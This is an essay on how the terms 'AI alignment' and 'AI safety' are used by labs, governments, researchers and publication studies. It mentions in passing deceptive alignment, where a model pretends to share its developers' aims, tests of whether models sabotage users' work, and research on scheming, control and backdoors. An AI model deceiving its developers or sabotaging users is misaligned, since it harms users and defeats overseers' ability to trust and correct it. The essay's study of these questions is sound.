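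A LessWrong reader objected that a safety team should first ask whether anyone can build self-improving AI safely, and oppose building it if not. An OpenAI safety researcher replied that testing whether the company's current path was safe was easier than answering the general question in advance. OpenAI then added a footnote to the post saying nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. The researcher's answer was reasonable about what can be measured, but it means that alignment researchers at OpenAI mostly study how to make the company's next system safe.

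In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in "a long line of safety exits and team disbandments". The word "alignment" now also appears in the company's product announcements. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page carried a headline about GPT-6 Cyber and "the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents".

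### Google DeepMind

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. Its current group, AGI Safety and Alignment, grew out of two earlier groups, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. In early 2025 the group organised its work around two themes. "AGI Alignment" covered interpretability and amplified oversight (helping people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones). "Frontier Safety" covered the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on the precautions Google should take as its models gain dangerous abilities.

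Alignment research and safety policy were never strictly separate. The Framework already dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, so some of the company's rules about alignment were in a safety document. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists alignment tests under DeepMind's Loss of Control team. It gives *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* as the company's "public alignment agenda".

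Rohin Shah, who helps lead the group, told applicants in 2025 that they did not need to have read hundreds of blog posts and papers on alignment. He expected them to understand the basic reasons for the work and be able to think about AI systems that don't exist yet. This was much less background than was usual on the Alignment Forum, where nearly everyone in the early years had read Yudkowsky's essays.

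By 2026 the group had changed its emphasis. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, called it the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. Frontier Safety had by then spread to many other teams at Google. "Alignment" appeared in the names of three of the group's research areas:

- Deep Alignment, which studies how to train Google's Gemini models so that they behave well, and how to carry this over to later systems.
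- Alignment Evaluations, which tests whether models would do things such as sabotage their users' work.
- Causal Alignment, which studies what experiments can reveal about an AI agent's beliefs and goals.

Deep Alignment is the newest of these and marks the largest change. The group used to prefer conceptual methods that might work for superintelligent AI. It avoided working on the Gemini teams' current priorities because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now picks projects likely to apply to future models and works with those teams to get the results into Google's products. In separate projects, the researchers studied which stages of training give Gemini its safety properties and trained models on artificial documents meant to instil good principles.

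Shah and Farquhar gave several reasons for the change. Current models may resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so methods that align current models have a good chance of working on those later ones. Choices that developers make now may also affect how later models turn out. And if progress is very fast, the next few versions of Gemini might do AI research themselves.

OpenAI's alignment researchers began working on the company's product with InstructGPT, and DeepMind's have now moved in the same direction. An outsider watching either group train a chatbot might see little difference between alignment and ordinary product work. Shah and Farquhar would distinguish the two kinds of work by whether the results are likely to hold for more dangerous systems, which nobody can fully check until those systems exist.

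### Anthropic

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, also has an Alignment Science team, and it had a blog for informal alignment research before OpenAI did. When someone suggested that Google DeepMind start one too, a researcher there answered that the group already posted such work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The researcher added that a separate site would attach the company's brand to the research, which would help the company's reputation more than it would help readers. The person who made the suggestion withdrew it.

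In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI carried out a joint trial of alignment tests. The *Shallow review* lists OpenAI's findings under the title "Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise: OpenAI Safety Tests", which uses both "alignment" and "safety". In 2026 Anthropic also published "alignment assessments" of incidents involving its models, where "alignment" is something to investigate after a particular event.

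### The UK's Alignment Project and Resolution

Governments have also used the name. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, set up an Alignment Team and a £30 million fund called the Alignment Project. According to the announcement quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board*, the fund offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and access to private investors. It invited applicants from fields ranging from computer science to cognitive science. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Researchers could now get government money for "alignment" without belonging to the community that had introduced the term.

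OpenAI, one of the Project's funders, argued that companies need to do much of their alignment work while building models, but that they have no advantage over outsiders in many kinds of research. It wanted independent teams to explore theories and approaches that might not fit any one organisation's plans.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and an adviser to the Alignment Journal, took this argument further. In 2026 he and other members of the Alignment Team joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, to launch a large nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later Irving announced its new name, Resolution, because a friend and former colleague had launched a startup called Sequent about a month before them. "Resolution" refers to a method of proof in logic and a technique in geometry, and Irving also connected it with the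 AI "singularity".

Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Of this, $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Resolution's founders describe most alignment work at AI companies as reactive. The methods may work, but they give little insight into when they will fail. Resolution wants principled reasons to believe that a model which behaves well in training and tests will also behave well on long real-world tasks. One approach is to prove that, under stated assumptions, a training method makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely given enough training time and data. The founders do not expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to bring practice closer to the conditions in which such a proof would hold.

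They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them better access to models, but decided against it. They thought the companies' safety research had narrowed to too few approaches. They also thought that if they found only evidence that alignment is hard, they "might need to yell", and could do so more loudly from outside.

Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the mathematical subject that Raymond Arnold in 2018 thought too narrow to name a forum after. The researcher who announced the team in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* considered most AI safety work, including the team's own, unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI comes soon. The researcher generally put a higher priority on delaying or stopping the race to build such AI, but saw some value in continuing to work towards the knowledge that alignment would need.

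## "Alignment" or "safety": who uses which name

Google DeepMind put both words in the name of its AGI Safety and Alignment group, and many people use them interchangeably. Others distinguish between them, although the word they prefer has changed over the years. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), David Krueger recalls a researcher telling him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

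### Krueger's account

As Krueger remembers it, people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable. The term also covered problems that nobody found far-fetched, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger gives the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of this broadening.

The broader name, "AI safety", attracted people who did not share the original concern about existential risk. Yarin Gal, who was one of the first two research directors of the UK's AI Safety Institute along with Krueger, identified with "AI safety" but not with "AI existential safety". Members of the community had popularised the longer phrase because "AI safety" had become too broad, although that breadth had seemed useful a few years before.

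In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk, but that "AI alignment" had become more popular and was more specific to that risk. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger recalls that after alignment techniques made GPT-3 easy to use, researchers who had dismissed the whole problem started using the word "alignment", mostly to mean getting language models to do what we want.

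"AI safety" again became short for existential safety, though it still covers other concerns. Krueger adds that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry used the phrase's association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The association was easy to make because developers had begun by trying to correct racial and gender bias in language models.

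This is one participant's account, and its last step rests largely on a remark by one unnamed researcher. The earlier steps are consistent with the dates of other events. Rohin Shah used "alignment" in the name of a newsletter from April 2018, and the Alignment Forum opened that year. Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. By 2021 the word was well established, at least among people who followed the subject.

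There is less evidence that the two words have since changed places. OpenAI was using "alignment" to describe a commercial product by January 2022, when it announced InstructGPT. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, found that only 47% knew the AI alignment problem "well" or "fairly well". Most did not know more specialised ideas that safety researchers take for granted. The survey doesn't refute Krueger, because it asked about the alignment problem and not about a job title. Krueger is describing, roughly, people who work on aligning chatbots and may never have read the arguments about extinction.

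### Arguments for each name

One argument for the name "safety" is that outsiders understand it without explanation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed it first of three arguments for "AGI safety" in *Branding*. Byrnes wrote that engineers, politicians and military leaders start nodding when they hear "safety" but have no idea what to make of "AI alignment". In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, James Miller, who teaches undergraduates about the subject at Smith College, gave the same reason for preferring "AI safety".

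Byrnes's second argument was that many people in the field work on things that are not exactly alignment, such as boxing, forecasting, and AI systems limited in the tasks they can do or their effect on the world. "AGI safety" could cover all of these and leave "alignment" for the work on values. The third argument was that even "value alignment" is misleading. If love is a human value, an AI aligned with human values might seem to be one that falls in love, when people want an AI that helps humans fall in love.

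The second argument depends on a narrow definition of alignment. Yudkowsky's definition included boxing and forecasting, so he would not have needed another word for them. Byrnes proposed "AGI safety" rather than "AI safety", and the narrower term excludes most of the work on self-driving cars that had made people want a different name.

People who prefer "alignment" mostly want that exclusion. A participant in the same thread as Miller explained that MIRI and others used the word to separate their problem from other questions of AI ethics and security, which do not threaten human existence. The participant conceded that the jargon could confuse newcomers. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* objects to "safety" on the different grounds that ordinary engineers do not treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else, and that the aim with AI should be to get extremely good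 long-term outcomes without killing everyone on the way. Yudkowsky made much the same point when he remarked that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety".

In reply to Byrnes's claim about military leaders, one person said that a friend who had visited Washington reported that these leaders distinctly dislike the word "safety", because their job is to make some people unsafe. Another participant doubted that anyone so senior thinks that way, and suggested that the leaders might hear "safety" as a call for a ban, as gun owners might. The counterexample to the reported dislike was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which has run programmes called Safe Genes and Safe Documents.

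### When "solving alignment" is not enough

Krueger's second essay is mainly a complaint about "alignment". Researchers often talk as if "solving alignment" and preventing a catastrophe were the same achievement, and Krueger thinks this hides several problems.

One is what Krueger calls the assurance problem, or how anyone can tell that an AI is aligned. Developers train a model by trial and error, much as one trains a dog with treats, rather than writing goals into it, and they cannot easily check which goals it has learned. Krueger argues that when a company says its model is aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company. Current methods are also unreliable, so the useful question is how aligned a system has to be, which nobody knows.

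How well a system must understand its owner's values may depend on what the system does. A translation app only has to translate when someone asks. An agent that acts on its own initiative must understand those values much better, because the owner may be unable to take back control. A researcher who calls today's models "pretty aligned" is usually thinking of something like the app, but Krueger expects companies to build more of the agents.

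Even a perfect alignment method would leave open whose intentions or values the AI should have. Krueger co-wrote a paper on "gradual disempowerment", which argues that AI systems may end up aligned with institutions such as companies, whose fundamental aim is profit and not people's welfare. A small group could also use AI systems to stage a coup, and in both cases the systems would be doing what their operators want.

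This objection is convincing against anyone who uses "alignment" in Christiano's sense and then promises good outcomes. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's broad sense, in which a world run by indifferent corporations would hardly count as success. In practice, the problem arises when people define the word narrowly to report progress and broadly to explain why that progress matters. Krueger notes that all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. "Safety" can mislead in the same way, since someone who uses it to mean only "won't cause extinction" could call an AI safe even if it killed thousands of people every year.

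### Two governments drop "safety"

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Home Office to set up a team on criminal misuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

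Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). After dropping "safety" from its name, the institute had an Alignment Team and a fund called the Alignment Project. Its research seems to have changed less than its name, except that the government now explicitly put bias outside its focus.

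In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the UK institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign of a larger shift by the government towards military and security uses of AI. It warned that the most advanced models have weaknesses that make such uses a security risk in themselves.

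The American institute, where Christiano had been head of AI safety, dropped "safety" from its name on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The center would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would argue against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its listed task closest to alignment was looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems.

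Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, described the change as a move away from reducing long-term risk and towards speed and competition with other countries. Lutnick's statement supports that reading and fits Krueger's claim that political attacks on "safety" led to some rebranding, though the British government gave a different reason for its choice. Neither case fits Byrnes's picture of officials who respond well to the word "safety", since those in charge in both countries preferred to talk about security.

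### The division from AI ethics

By the time governments were dropping "safety", AI ethics researchers had long disputed who was entitled to the name. They have their own conferences, chiefly FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). Their quarrel with people worried about extinction became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Researchers who work on AI's harms replied that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of damage that AI companies were already doing.

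Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, set out the stereotypes on each side in order to take them apart. They call the two camps "Ethics" and "Alignment", and give "AI safety" as another name for the second. They don't much like any of these words:

- "Safety", used only for extinction, implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it affects.
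- "Alignment" can be a euphemism. It sounds mild to call it "misalignment" when software unfairly costs someone a job. The word also suggests bringing two well-defined things into line, although people's preferences conflict and change.
- "Ethics" is misleading as a name for one side, because the case for protecting future generations is also an argument in moral philosophy.

Each camp accuses the other of bad reasoning and bad faith. The ethics camp sees the alignment camp as a narrow, well-funded elite that invents probabilities for disasters and diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. The alignment camp complains that its critics use insults such as "spicy autocorrect" instead of arguments and ignore how fast AI is improving. Bristow and colleagues attribute much of this conflict to a disagreement about facts. The alignment camp expects that people will eventually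 be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, whereas the ethics camp thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Anyone who accepts one of these forecasts will find the other side's priorities hard to excuse. The two camps still support many of the same policies, and neither trusts technology companies to regulate themselves.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied one side of this dispute more closely in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They looked at community building through online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, the writing of research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", which shares moral convictions and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Many of its ideas came from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do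 the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Large donations in 2022 helped the community grow, and it outlasted the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that some of the money came from.

This is useful evidence that a distinct community exists and of how it recruits, but it doesn't show what the members call themselves, since "AI safety epistemic community" is the researchers' own label. Bristow and colleagues called much the same people "Alignment".

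In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) test the obvious definition of "AI safety" as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but that it does not describe how researchers and governance organisations use the term. People often treat work that meets the definition as marginal to AI safety or outside it. The Alignment Journal's editors openly make a similar division by excluding most work on ethics and governance.

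In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued for a wider use of "safety". They feared that tying the word to extinction would put off researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. In the 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers they selected, the most common concern was how AI handles noisy or unusual data. This shows that "AI safety" can describe a lot of ordinary engineering. But they searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which made such papers likely to turn up. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the people worried about extinction do much of their writing.

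### Sorting the published papers

Three larger studies have tried to measure the division. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They had a language model check the results and kept 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

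They then measured homophily, the share of ties in a network that join people of the same kind, counting two people as tied if they had written a paper together. Homophily was 83.1%, whereas it would be about 50% for two equal groups whose members chose co-authors at random. It was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

These three percentages agree exactly if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. But just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. The division between specialists is real, but many authors have worked on both subjects.

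Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, and concluded that the fields depend on a few people to connect them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, whatever they work on.

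Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years by their titles and abstracts. They defined AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers, of which there were 1,213 that year. Over the whole period they counted 2,182 safety papers:

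| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness (resistance to hostile inputs) | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising very capable AI) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Everything else | 200 | 9.2% |

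Alignment's share of AI safety depends on which topics count as alignment. The 18.2% figure leaves out scalable oversight and agent foundations, which most members of the Alignment Forum would also count. Including them raises the share to 25%. Adding interpretability, which Google DeepMind listed under "AGI Alignment" in 2025, raises it to 60%.

Silva and Oduro mainly asked whose harm counts as a safety problem. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that under their definition, most work on social bias counts as ethics, so they also checked the vocabulary of each abstract. Some papers found that methods for aligning models or making them less toxic harm speakers of African American English. Those papers also described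 the harm as a matter of ethics, not safety.

They were surprised to find only 28 papers on subjects such as scheming, control and biological weapons, and took this as a sign that safety research neglects the catastrophes it warns about. The number may be low partly because much of this work appears on forums and company websites, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers. No conference is devoted solely to AI safety, so they collected the safety papers from their earlier review and the websites of 35 research groups and some individuals. Words such as "injustice" and "participatory" distinguished the ethics papers, while "catastrophic" and "backdoor" distinguished the safety papers. The two collections have still become more similar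 over the years, mainly because the safety papers have moved towards the ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

Researchers also disagree on how the two names relate. Roytburg and Miller describe "alignment" as the shared goal of safety and ethics, which safety treats as a problem of control and ethics as a problem of justice. Silva and Oduro treat alignment training as one branch of safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines safety as the broad effort to prevent harm from AI, including law and company procedures, and alignment as the technical problem at its core.

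### Surveys of what people call themselves

These studies all classify papers or observe a group, and none measures how many people call their own work "alignment" and how many call it "safety". Counting the words in papers would not answer that question either, because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images, which is partly why Silva and Oduro avoided keyword searches.

No survey published so far seems to have asked people which name they use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of experts in AI safety and ethics, asked for each person's main research area, but one answer option combined both names as "AI safety/alignment". *Community polls on alignment controversies II* invited readers to say where "the alignment community" stands on disputed questions, so the organisers had already chosen the name. Their panel of 15 "alignment researchers" included the blogger Scott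 Alexander and Jeff Sebo of New York University, which shows how broadly some people apply the term.

The closest thing to a direct test is a set of informal Twitter polls, reported in *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, on whether "alignment" refers only to making an AI pursue a chosen goal or also to choosing the right one. Respondents split about evenly. Twitter polls are weak evidence, but if the split is real, a count of people who say they work on alignment would not show which of the two problems they work on.
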